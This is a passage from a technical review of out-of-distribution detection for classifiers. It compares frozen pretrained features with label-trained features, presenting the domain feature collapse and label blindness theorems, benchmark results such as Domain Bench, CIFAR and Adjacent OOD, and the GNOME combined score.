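GROOD did badly where the classes differed in ways that captions rarely mention. On the hardest split of a dataset of aircraft variants, its AUROC was 54% and it classified 71% of the known aircraft correctly, compared with 82% and 92% for a method that trained its features on the task. On house-number digits, with six digits as ID and four as OOD, GROOD's AUROC was 76%, compared with 97% for the task-trained method. The researchers attribute the lower score to the neighbouring digits visible in many of those pictures, since CLIP learned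 to respond to all the text in an image.

In one test, GROOD, a system built on general features, went against the usual pattern by detecting new classes better than a change of style. With photographs of 173 kinds of object as ID data, its AUROC was 91.5% on photographs of new kinds of object and only 71.8% on clip art of the original 173 kinds. CLIP's training may explain this, because a caption usually names the object and often leaves out the style. The linear classifier also uses the task's labels. So a frozen model's strengths depend on what its pretraining rewarded, which may not include sensitivity to the source.

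### The theory of domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* examines classifiers whose training images all come from one domain. For example, a classifier for types of colon tissue is trained only on microscope images of tissue. Recognising an image as a tissue slide would be very useful for rejecting a satellite photograph, but it doesn't help distinguish the tissue types, so the classifier can fit its labels without learning to do it.

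The theorem divides an input $x$ into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and assumes that the two parts are statistically independent and that the class features fully determine the label $y$. It also assumes that training finds the features $z$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y)$$

Here $I(a;b)$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. It is zero when the two are independent. In this objective, called the information bottleneck, the first term penalises all information that $z$ contains about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The theorem considers only features that keep all the information the input contains about the label, so that $I(x;y\mid z)=0$.

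The proof compares the features that meet this condition. They all carry the same amount of information about the label, so only the first term can differ between them. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without any randomness, so the first term equals the entropy $H(z)$, the average number of bits needed to record $z$. The best features are therefore the ones that carry this information about the label in the fewest bits.

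Suppose there are four equally common types of tissue, which take two bits to tell apart. Features that depend only on $x_d$ contain nothing about the type, so they fail the condition. Features that record the type and one independent bit about the domain have an entropy of three bits, one more than necessary. Features that depend only on $x_y$ can do the job in two. The minimum therefore satisfies

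$$I(x_d;z)=0$$

and this complete loss of domain information is domain feature collapse. The paper's illustration is Barney, a purple cartoon character that a model might classify as a dinosaur because its colour played no part in training. Datasets such as ImageNet should suffer less, since their classes span many domains and recognising the domain helps to predict the class. That would explain why the standard image tests hardly revealed the problem.

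Predicting from this result that a detector will fail also requires assuming that a network that doesn't use domain features in training will still not use them when they take new values. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the domain never changes in the training distribution. Two networks can compute identical features for every tissue slide and respond quite differently to a satellite photograph, because the training loss doesn't depend on satellite photographs.

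*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a 2026 paper by the same group, closes this gap for a linear model trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A weight that responds to a direction without label information adds to the penalty without improving predictions, so the best solution removes it. The features then stay the same however far an input moves in that direction. This gives a reason to expect weak domain features in deep networks too, but doesn't prove it, because deep networks are not linear.

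Real training may also compress the input only partly. *Domain Feature Collapse* covers this case with Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for any decision based on limited information. If half the inputs come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, and the features carry $I$ bits about which is which, the error rate $e$ of any detector must satisfy

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\;\ge\;1-I$$

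With 0.1 bits, for instance, even the best possible detector would be wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Domain Bench and the domain filter

The researchers tested the theory on Domain Bench, a collection of 11 image datasets that each cover one narrow domain, such as colon tissue, satellite images, food, playing cards or yoga poses. They trained classifiers on about two-thirds of the classes in each dataset and held out the rest as new classes from the same domain. They also tested on images from other domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. They repeated the experiments with five random choices of held-out classes.

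The figures below are false-alarm rates, the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The averages exclude one dataset, Rock. DINOv2 is a vision model pretrained on images without labels, and ResNet-50 is an older network that the researchers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

| Features and score | False alarms, new classes (%) | False alarms, other domains (%) |
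|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 frozen, nearest neighbour | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned, MSP | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned, nearest neighbour, with domain filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same network and score and differ only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain raised false alarms on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%, but lowered them on new classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. The trade-off seen in RoBERTa therefore also appears in a vision model.

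Frozen features help little within a domain, as the new-class column shows. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Mahalanobis distance in frozen DINOv2 features caught 95% of the unseen colon tissue types only by flagging every normal slide as well. Some of the same researchers had already proved an opposite theorem, about features learned without labels.

The domain filter in the last row uses the frozen model as a first check. It measures the distance from an input to its 50th-nearest training image in frozen DINOv2 features, and flags the input if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same distances for training images. Inputs that pass go to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned features. With the nearest-neighbour detector, the filter improved detection of inputs from other domains in all five repetitions on every dataset, and on average it barely changed the results for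 new classes.

On colon tissue, the filter helped one particularly weak detector, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing a confidence score. The filter reduced ReAct's false-alarm rate on other domains from 61.2% to 0.7%, while the rate on new tissue types rose from 39.0% to 40.6%.

The filter depends on clean training data. In the Rock dataset, which contains photographs of rock types, one marble example appears to be a kitchen countertop. Outliers like this push the 99th-percentile limit so far out that foreign images pass, and the filtered nearest-neighbour detector still had a false-alarm rate of 52.5%. Setting the limit at the 98th percentile lowered the rate to 27.9%. The frozen features on their own, without a fixed cut-off, had a rate of 6.6%, so they did not cause the high rate.

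DINOv2 may have seen images like the test images during pretraining, so the researchers included chest X-rays as a check. They assumed that both X-rays and tissue slides were unfamiliar to the model. Frozen DINOv2 told the two apart with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### How far real networks compress their inputs

Collapse was not complete in the benchmark, because a score computed from the fine-tuned features could still detect a change of domain. For the ResNet-50 trained on kidney tissue, MSP had a false-alarm rate of 76.6% on other domains, while Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network's features, had a rate of 3.8%. The features contained information about the domain that MSP did not use.

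*Domain Feature Collapse* cites ReAct's 41.0% false-alarm rate on chest X-rays, with colon tissue as ID data, as evidence that the collapse affects nearby domains as well as distant ones. But plain MSP, without a filter, had a rate of only 3.3% on the same images and network, so ReAct's high rate comes from its score rather than from the collapse.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information. Good detection proves that the features contain domain information, but the features may also contain it when detection is poor.

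Research on compression in general is also divided. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017 that networks first fit the labels and then spend a long phase discarding irrelevant information. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues note that researchers had confirmed this only partly, and only for very small or special networks. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

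Some of the disagreement seems to come from differences in task and training. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one study that found no compression in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, and another that found it when the task included irrelevant information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment on the same digits in which compression appeared with weight decay but not with plain cross-entropy training. Domain features are irrelevant to the labels, and the Domain Bench classifiers were trained with weight decay, so both findings of compression favour the collapse theory.

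More basically, mutual information may be the wrong quantity. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in a network without randomness, for many common activation functions, the mutual information between input and features is either infinite or a constant that training can't change. Such a network can store details of its input in arbitrarily small variations of its features. A detector needs differences large enough to measure, so the relevant quantity is how much training shrinks them.

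*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures this shrinking directly, using effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank of a fine-tuned ResNet-50's features was close to the number of training classes. For example, the network trained on six classes of colon tissue computes 2,048 numbers per image, but they varied in only about five directions. On the other two datasets, whose images are much more varied, the effective rank was 79 for six classes of waste and 308 for five classes of rock.

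In the six compressed cases, images from other domains still had more activity outside the class directions than normal images did in 28 of 30 training runs. So compression makes the domain signal faint but doesn't remove it. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions with little variation, did better than MSP on the same features.

But the degree of compression predicted detection performance poorly. The kidney-tissue and rock classifiers each had five classes in this study, but their effective ranks were about 5 and 308, respectively. According to the theory, the rock classifier should have been much better at detecting images from other domains. Yet in the Domain Bench results for the same type of network, Mahalanobis distance had a false-alarm rate of 44.2% on rock and 3.8% on kidney tissue. The rock dataset has only about 1,200 training images, and they vary so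 much that the normal range is very wide. This makes images from other domains harder to exclude, whatever information the features retain.

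## The case for features trained on the task's labels

In the single-domain tests, detectors using frozen features identified images from other domains almost perfectly but missed most new classes. Researchers who favour label-trained features consider those missed classes the more serious failure. Two photographs of faces can differ in the person, the lighting, the camera angle and the expression, and only the task's labels determine which of these differences makes a new class. A network trained without those labels may learn features that encode the person and the lighting but not the expression, and a detector using them could not detect an unfamiliar expression.

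Experiments in 2021 showed that fine-tuning a network on the known classes could make images from new classes much easier to detect. A 2025 theorem gave conditions under which detection must fail if the features were learned without the labels.

### Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) addresses a test that was difficult for earlier detectors, the best of which had an AUROC of about 85%. The ID data is CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD data is CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. Both contain animals and vehicles at the same low resolution, so resolution and general subject matter help little in telling them apart.

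They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer (ViT) already trained to label ImageNet-21k, a very large set of photographs. Mahalanobis distance in the fine-tuned features reached an AUROC of 95.5%, and 96.2% with a variant combining the ViT and a ResNet. The researchers scored about 96% when they sorted images by hand. A perfect score is probably impossible because some classes overlap. For example, vans appear in both CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class.

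In a companion paper, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured a score of 67.2% for the same kind of network before fine-tuning and 94.4% after. They also tested BERT on CLINC's unknown intents and a BERT-style model on bacterial DNA. The bacteria test has ten known classes, all discovered before 2011, and its OOD sequences come from classes discovered after 2016. The table gives AUROC in percent.

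| Model, ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Relative Mahalanobis, pretrained | Relative Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 94.4 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 89.7 | 98.8 |
| BERT, CLINC and unknown intents | 75.5 | 97.9 | 92.0 | 97.6 |
| BERT-style model, known and new bacteria | 48.5 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 72.0 |

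Fine-tuning helped in every row, with both scores. But the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced in that paper, recovers much of the gain without any fine-tuning. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$S_{\mathrm{RMD}}(x)=-\min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)\right]$$

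The two terms of relative Mahalanobis distance nearly cancel in directions where the classes do not differ. Plain Mahalanobis distance adds these directions up, and their random variation can hide the useful signal. For example, if inputs are normally distributed along 500 directions that carry no information about class, those directions together add about 500 to the squared distance of every input, with a standard deviation of about 32. A new class that adds 20 in the informative directions is then hard to notice. When Ren and colleagues simulated data with one informative direction and many uninformative ones, plain distance had an AUROC of 83% and relative distance had 100%.

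On CIFAR-100, changing the formula raised the pretrained ViT's AUROC by 12.7 points, almost half of the 27.2 points that plain distance gained from fine-tuning. On CLINC, changing the formula achieved about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning. So the pretrained features already contained a good deal of information about the new classes that plain distance did not use. Both formulas use the task's labels to compute the class averages, so these results support using labels somewhere in the detector, but give weaker support to training the features on them.

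In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Fort and colleagues gave the detector labelled pictures from each unknown class and trained a linear classifier on the features. With one picture per class, AUROC was 88.7% for the pretrained features and 98.7% for the fine-tuned ones. With a hundred per class, the pretrained features reached 97.7%, so even before fine-tuning, the ViT's features contained much of the information needed to detect the new classes.

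One reason may be that its pretraining also used labels. ImageNet-21k has thousands of categories, including ordinary animals and vehicles, so the ViT had probably seen labeled examples of most of the "unknown" CIFAR-10 classes. Fort and colleagues compared the ViT with DINO, a ViT pretrained without labels. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, DINO had an AUROC of 88.8%, while a label-pretrained ViT, stopped early to match DINO's classification accuracy, had 93.1%. The two pretraining methods differ in other ways too, so labels may not explain all of the gap.

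More training on the task's labels did not always improve detection. On the bacteria test, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning and fell to 55.9% by the end. Fort and colleagues reported the higher figure, using other unknown bacteria to help choose when to stop training. Ren and colleagues saw a similar fall in a smaller network trained from scratch, but relative Mahalanobis distance improved along with classification accuracy and then levelled off.

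### The label blindness theorem

The CIFAR results show that labels helped in particular cases. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) asked when a detector built without labels is certain to fail. They use "label blindness" to mean that features carry no information about the task's labels.

The theorem assumes that an input $x$ consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. For example, if we rotate each photograph in a set of faces by a random multiple of 90 degrees, $x_1$ could be the angle and $x_2$ the facial expression. Because the angle is random, knowing it doesn't help predict the expression.

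A common way to train a network without labels, using only $x_1$, is to have it predict how far a picture has been rotated. This works because the program that rotated the picture already has the angle, $y_1$. Since $y_1$ depends on $x_1$ alone, $H(y_1\mid x_1)=0$, meaning that no uncertainty about $y_1$ remains once $x_1$ is known.

The theorem then uses the same information-bottleneck objective as the theory of domain feature collapse, with $y_1$ in place of the task's label. It assumes that training finds the smallest representation $z$ that still contains everything needed for $y_1$. Recording the expression as well as the angle would take more bits without making the angle any easier to predict, so the best $z$ leaves it out:

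$$I(x_2;z)=0$$

The argument is that task-agnostic training discards information that is not useful for its own objective, including information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. This is the reverse of domain feature collapse, in which training on labels discards information about the domain.

Finally, suppose the task's label $y_2$ depends only on $x_2$, as a label for expression would. Since $z$ contains no information about $x_2$, it contains none about $y_2$ either, so $I(y_2;z)=0$.

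A lemma shows that training only on photographs of happy or sad faces does not avoid this by making the network learn about happiness and sadness. Expression and angle are independent, so selecting photographs by expression does not change the distribution of angles. The training problem therefore stays the same, and the network learns the same kind of solution whichever expressions the photographs show.

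An angry face then produces features with the same distribution as a happy one. No score computed from those features can do better than chance, so AUROC is 50% and FPR95 is 95%. Neither a better scoring formula nor examples of angry faces would help as long as the features stay fixed.

### When the parts are only nearly independent

Real properties of an image are rarely independent, and Yang and colleagues extend the argument with Fano's inequality. For a label with $K$ possible values, the error rate $e$ of any method that predicts the label from $z$ must satisfy

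$$H_b(e)+e\log_2(K-1)\;\ge\;H(y_2)-I(z;y_2)$$

where $H_b(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the features. With seven equally common expressions, the label has an entropy of 2.81 bits. Features with no information about it give an error rate of at least 86%, the same as guessing. If they carry 0.1 bits, the error rate is still at least 71%.

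A detector only has to decide whether an expression is a known one, which is easier than naming it. But features cannot carry more information about whether an expression is known than they carry about the expression. If half the faces show new expressions and the features carry 0.01 bits about expression, any detector will be wrong at least 44% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this approximate label blindness, and it is the version they test.

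The theorem assumes the same complete compression as the theory of domain feature collapse, so it is open to the same doubts about whether real networks compress that much. For some objectives, it's also unclear whether independence holds even roughly. SimCLR, for instance, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture among copies of other pictures. A person's expression could help the network match them, but it can probably do so by recognising the person, the background or the lighting, so only measurement can show whether it also learns expressions.

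### Held-out expressions, cars and dishes

Most earlier tests could not reveal label blindness because their OOD images came from a different dataset, so the source changed as well as the classes. Yang and colleagues built a test, Adjacent OOD, in which known and unknown classes come from the same dataset. They held out 25% of the classes at random, trained on the rest, and repeated this for three splits.

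They argue that almost any deployed system can meet inputs like these. Any finite training set could miss a class, and a dataset of diseases compiled today cannot contain a disease that first appears next year. This shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is in a given application.

The experiments used three datasets: about 36,000 faces labelled with seven expressions, 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car, often differing only in model and year, and 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. The supervised detector used the top-class probability of a ResNet-50 trained on the labels. The label-free detectors used the same type of network, trained with SimCLR or to predict rotation, and measured the Mahalanobis distance to a single centre for all the training data. Another detector used diffusion inpainting, in which a generative model fills in masked parts of a picture, and measured how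 far the result differed from the original.

The last two rows of the table show results for CLIPN, a version of CLIP trained further to recognise when a description does not fit an image. CLIPN is a zero-shot detector, meaning it is given the names of the known classes but is not trained on the task's images. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
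| Supervised, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, MSP | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" rule | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

On faces and cars, all the detectors trained without labels performed close to chance. Rotation comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, and it did no better than chance on any of the three datasets. SimCLR learned some useful features on the food dataset, but still scored 14 points below the supervised network.

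With a nearest-neighbour score, SimCLR's features separated the faces from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 99.7%, but detected held-out expressions with an AUROC of only 52.0%. A standard test, which takes its out-of-distribution inputs from a different dataset, would have made this detector look nearly perfect.

The gap was smaller where the classes look less alike. When classes were held out of CIFAR-10, SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance reached 77.6%, against 85.3% for the supervised network. On CIFAR-100, the two reached 70.2% and 78.3%. SimCLR had the better FPR95 on CIFAR-10, at 69.1% against 73.0%. Many training objectives would produce features that can tell an aeroplane from a dog, but not features that can tell two model years of a car apart.

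### Why CLIPN did well on cars and food

CLIPN outperformed the supervised network on cars and food under two of its three scoring rules. Under the third, "compete to win", it scored 65.0% on cars and 70.9% on food, both below the supervised network's scores. On faces, it did worse than the supervised network under all three rules.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in CLIPN's training data. Many pictures of cars have captions with the make and model, and captions for food often name the dish, but captions containing "angry" often belong to pictures without a human face, such as one of a fist. So the model had already learned distinctions close to the task's labels for cars and food, but not for facial expressions. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers looked at example images and did not measure how closely the captions match the labels.

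Fort and colleagues had already found that class names can greatly affect the performance of such models. When they gave CLIP only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names as alternatives raised it to 94.7%, without any training on either dataset. The second approach requires knowing the out-of-distribution classes in advance.

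These results change the argument for labels. A detector still needs information about which differences matter, but that information can come from captions or class names, without fine-tuning on labelled examples.

### Labels help most with similar classes

A second theory, from *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024), predicts that labels help more when the OOD inputs resemble the training data. If a classifier is trained on two breeds of cat, labels should help it more in detecting a third breed than in detecting a dog, which already looks different enough.

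The theory represents the training data as a graph. Each point is an image or an altered copy, such as a cropped or blurred version. Without labels, the strength of the link between two points is the probability that the same original image produces both. Labels add links between points of the same class. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of links, so strongly linked points get similar features. An OOD image gets its features from its links to the training images.

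Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the reduction that labels bring to a bound on the error of the best linear classifier for separating ID from OOD features. Under the theorem's assumptions, and leaving out minor constants,

$$\mathcal{G}\;\ge\;\frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\left[1+\lVert A_{\mathrm{OI}}\rVert^2\left(2N^2-\lVert A\rVert^2\right)\right]\lVert q\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of ID and OOD points, $C$ is a positive constant, and $\phi_l$ is the weight given to the label links. $A$ contains the links among ID points without labels, $A_{\mathrm{OI}}$ the links between OOD and ID points, and $q$ the links from each ID point to each class. Since $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is below $2N^2$, the guaranteed benefit grows as the OOD images become more strongly linked to the training images.

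The formula compares upper bounds on the two errors, so a positive $\mathcal{G}$ doesn't prove that labels reduce the error itself. Du and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels and fitted a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as OOD data, labels raised AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%. With images of house numbers as OOD data, AUROC was about 99.96% with or without labels.

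In those tests, the linear classifier had learned from images in the same OOD dataset. When it learned from unrelated images instead, which is closer to real use, training the features on labels helped more. It raised AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by an average of about 6 points on the more distant datasets. The larger gain on the closer dataset fits the theory, although CIFAR-10 was the only close one tested. Even with labels, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 67.7%, so features trained on the right labels still worked poorly for detecting similar classes.

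### How far the argument reaches

The label blindness theorem does not cover models pretrained with labels or captions, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore excludes CLIP and the ViT that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned. It is less clear whether the theorem covers a model pretrained without labels on a broad range of images. The theorem would apply if the model's objective were independent of the task's labels, but an objective that requires a network to handle millions of varied images is unlikely to be independent of most labels people care about.

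The Adjacent OOD experiments have a similar limit. Apart from CLIPN, the label-free detectors were fairly small networks trained only on the task's images, resized to 64 by 64 pixels. A network trained on only a few thousand small pictures of cars has little chance to learn general features, so its failure is weak evidence that a large pretrained model would fail too.

The Domain Bench experiments included such a model. On new classes, *Domain Feature Collapse* reports an average AUROC of 65.1% for the nearest-neighbour score in frozen DINOv2 features and 75.8% after fine-tuning. Across all their scores, the label-trained networks had results between 73% and 79%. The frozen features therefore carried some information about the labels, but they performed about ten points worse. This comparison is the better evidence for label-trained features because it keeps the network and the score the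 same.

The Adjacent OOD test compares features less cleanly, because the detectors also differ in how they score inputs. The supervised detector used top-class probability, while SimCLR's used distance to a single centre and ignored the labels. Ren and colleagues had improved results with a better formula, so it would have been useful to score SimCLR's features with class averages too. Class averages could not make strictly label-blind features work, but they might have helped on food, where SimCLR was already well above chance.

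The benefit of labels also varies a lot between tasks. On colon tissue, the nearest-neighbour score had a false-alarm rate of 67.4% on new tissue types with frozen DINOv2 features and 40.0% with features from a fine-tuned ResNet-50. On kidney tissue, the rates were 89.3% and 92.6%, so the labels did not improve detection with that score.

A label-blind detector is sometimes good enough. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system that only has to detect whether a patient has any disease, where mistaking a new disease for a known one would do no harm. They also mention a dataset of Second World War aircraft. No new classes will appear, so if the dataset were complete, there would be no unseen classes for a detector to miss.

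The label-trained network also did poorly in the Adjacent OOD test. Its FPR95 was 88% on faces, 89% on cars and 81% on food, compared with 95% for guessing. It had the best result in the comparison on faces, but it was still too unreliable to use for detecting new expressions.

The theorem may explain why, because its proof doesn't require the learning objective to be label-free. Training on the known classes is also an objective, and it rewards only the features that separate those classes. If a network can tell happy faces from sad ones by the mouth alone, its features need not include the eyebrows, and a new expression that differs only in the eyebrows would have features similar to those of a known one. The known labels identify some of the differences that matter, but a new class may differ in a way the network didn't have to learn to separate the known ones.

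## The case for combining both in one score

The operator of a classifier rarely knows in advance whether an unfamiliar input will belong to a new class or come from a new source. Detectors that use frozen features tend to miss new classes, while those that use label-trained features tend to miss new sources. One response is to compute both representations and merge the results into a single score.

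Chen and colleagues built a combined score, called GNOME, after measuring the trade-off in RoBERTa. It needs no training beyond the usual fine-tuning, though every input must pass through both networks.

Combining the two scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. *CORE* (2026) points out that some earlier combined scores took both parts from the same features, so both parts could get worse together.

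### How GNOME works

For each input $x$, GNOME first computes two squared Mahalanobis distances to the nearest class average: $d_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)$ from the pretrained features and $d_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)$ from the fine-tuned ones. Each distance uses its own class averages and covariance matrix, computed from the same labelled training data.

The next step is to compute both distances for a set of ID validation examples and record their means, $m_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{ft}}$, and their standard deviations, $s_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{ft}}$. The score of a new input is then

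$$S_{\mathrm{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)-m_{\mathrm{pre}}}{s_{\mathrm{pre}}}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-m_{\mathrm{ft}}}{s_{\mathrm{ft}}}\right]$$

The threshold applies to this combined score and is set, as usual, so that 95% of ID validation examples pass. The researchers got similar results with nearest-neighbour distances in place of Mahalanobis distances.

Standardisation matters because the two distances can vary by very different amounts. Suppose that on normal inputs the first distance has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 200. An input five standard deviations above the mean on the first adds only 50 to the raw total, a quarter of the second's standard deviation. The raw average would then behave almost like the second detector alone.

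Chen and colleagues attribute this problem to differences between networks in the magnitude of their feature vectors. That can't be the full explanation for Mahalanobis distance, because doubling every feature also quadruples the covariance matrix and leaves the distance unchanged. But two sets of features with the same magnitude can produce distances with different spreads on new data, and standardising also corrects for that.

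GNOME gives both distances equal weight because we can't tell from ID data alone which weights are best. Any pair of weights has some threshold that accepts 95% of the ID examples, so comparing pairs requires OOD inputs. Choosing the weights using a few OOD examples would favour the kind of shift in those examples. For a sentiment classifier tested on IMDB reviews, nearly all the weight would go to the pretrained features, and the detector would again miss new classes. Chen and colleagues suggest training the weights only when the user has prior knowledge of the OOD data.

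### The invented example, continued

In the invented sentiment example, the general features detected only input A, a long positive review, and the tuned features detected only input B, a short sentence without an opinion. To combine the two squared distances, we assume they are independent on normal reviews. For these reviews, the general squared distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the tuned squared distance has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

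Two more inputs illustrate the drawbacks and benefits of combining the two distances. Input C is another short sentence, with a hint of approval, and has distances of 0.03 and 5.5. Input D is a lukewarm review of slightly unusual length, with distances of 5 and 3.5. The table omits GNOME's minus sign, so higher numbers indicate more unusual inputs.

| Input | General, standardised | Tuned, standardised | Average | Maximum |
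|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long positive review | 347 | −0.5 | 173 | 347 |
| B: short neutral sentence | −1.0 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| C: short, faintly positive sentence | −1.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| D: longer, lukewarm review | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of normal reviews | | | about 1.4 | about 2.8 |

The average flags both A and B, which neither detector could do alone. It misses C, which the tuned detector would have flagged because C's tuned distance of 5.5 is above that detector's cut-off of 3.84. C's very ordinary length brings its average below the cut-off despite its odd sentiment. An input as ordinary as C in the general features would need a tuned distance of about 6.3 for the average to flag it.

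Taking the larger of the two standardised distances catches C, because its ordinary length no longer offsets the other distance. But the maximum misses D, which is mildly unusual in both ways. Neither detector alone would flag D either, since its distances are below their cut-offs of about 6 and 3.84. Of these methods, only the average combines the weak evidence from both distances.

Taking the maximum also makes each detector less sensitive. Two detectors that each flag 5% of normal reviews would together flag nearly 10%, so both cut-offs must rise to keep the total at 5%. In this example, they rise from about 6 to 7.5 in the general features and from 3.84 to 4.9 in the tuned ones. A tuned distance of 4.5, which the tuned detector alone would flag, is now below the cut-off.

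### What GNOME gained on real text

On the eight dataset pairs that had shown the trade-off, GNOME performed nearly as well as the better representation for each kind of shift. The table gives FPR95 in percent and the number of times a network processes each input. All rows use Mahalanobis distance.

| Features | Network passes | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
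| Pretrained | 1 | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Two fine-tuned models | 2 | 81.4 | 30.8 | 56.1 |
| Five fine-tuned models | 5 | 80.6 | 30.1 | 55.4 |
| GNOME | 2 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

For the rows with two and five fine-tuned models, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa from different random seeds and added up their scores. This tests whether adding any other model would help as much as GNOME's combination does. Five copies were slightly better than one at detecting new classes and no better at detecting new sources, presumably because all of them had lost the same information. GNOME did far better with two passes, so its gain comes from the difference between the two representations.

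GNOME is still a compromise, and a user who knew which shift to expect would usually do better with one representation. It did worse than the better single detector on seven of the eight pairs, and on the eighth, AGNews, it gained less than one point. The largest loss was with Wikipedia comments as ID data and tweets as OOD data, where GNOME accepted 85.9% of the tweets, compared with 73.7% for the pretrained features alone.

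A clearer benefit appeared when the OOD texts differed in both task and source. GNOME's FPR95, averaged over two ID datasets, was 13.0%, against 17.9% for pretrained features and 32.3% for fine-tuned ones. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID dataset, both GNOME and the pretrained features accepted almost none of the OOD texts. With SST-2, GNOME accepted 26%, compared with 36% for pretrained features and 49% for fine-tuned ones. As with input D, evidence from both representations adds up for these texts.

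How much merging helps depends on the quality of the pretrained features. Averaging the token vectors of RoBERTa's first and last layers made the pretrained detector better at detecting new classes. With those features, the pretrained detector's average FPR95 was 41.8% and GNOME's was 35.9%, so the gain from merging shrank from about 14 points to 6. With BERT, GNOME accepted 65% of the OOD inputs under non-semantic shift, since neither of its two parts detected them well.

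### Tests of the recipe

Chen and colleagues removed or changed the steps of GNOME one at a time. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Standardised? | Combination | Non-semantic | Semantic | Both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Average | 36.9 | 36.1 | 13.0 |
| Yes | Maximum | 38.3 | 37.9 | 14.0 |
| No | Average | 44.0 | 33.3 | 20.5 |
| No | Maximum | 45.3 | 33.9 | 24.8 |

Without standardisation, the detector became about seven points worse at detecting non-semantic shift and three points better at detecting semantic shift. It behaved more like the fine-tuned features, which suggests that their distances varied more and dominated the raw average. Chen and colleagues also tried rescaling each distance by its minimum and maximum, which worked less well than using the mean and standard deviation.

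The average beat the maximum in every setting, but by less than two points when the distances were standardised. This benchmark is therefore only weak evidence for preferring the average, and a different mix of OOD inputs might favour the maximum.

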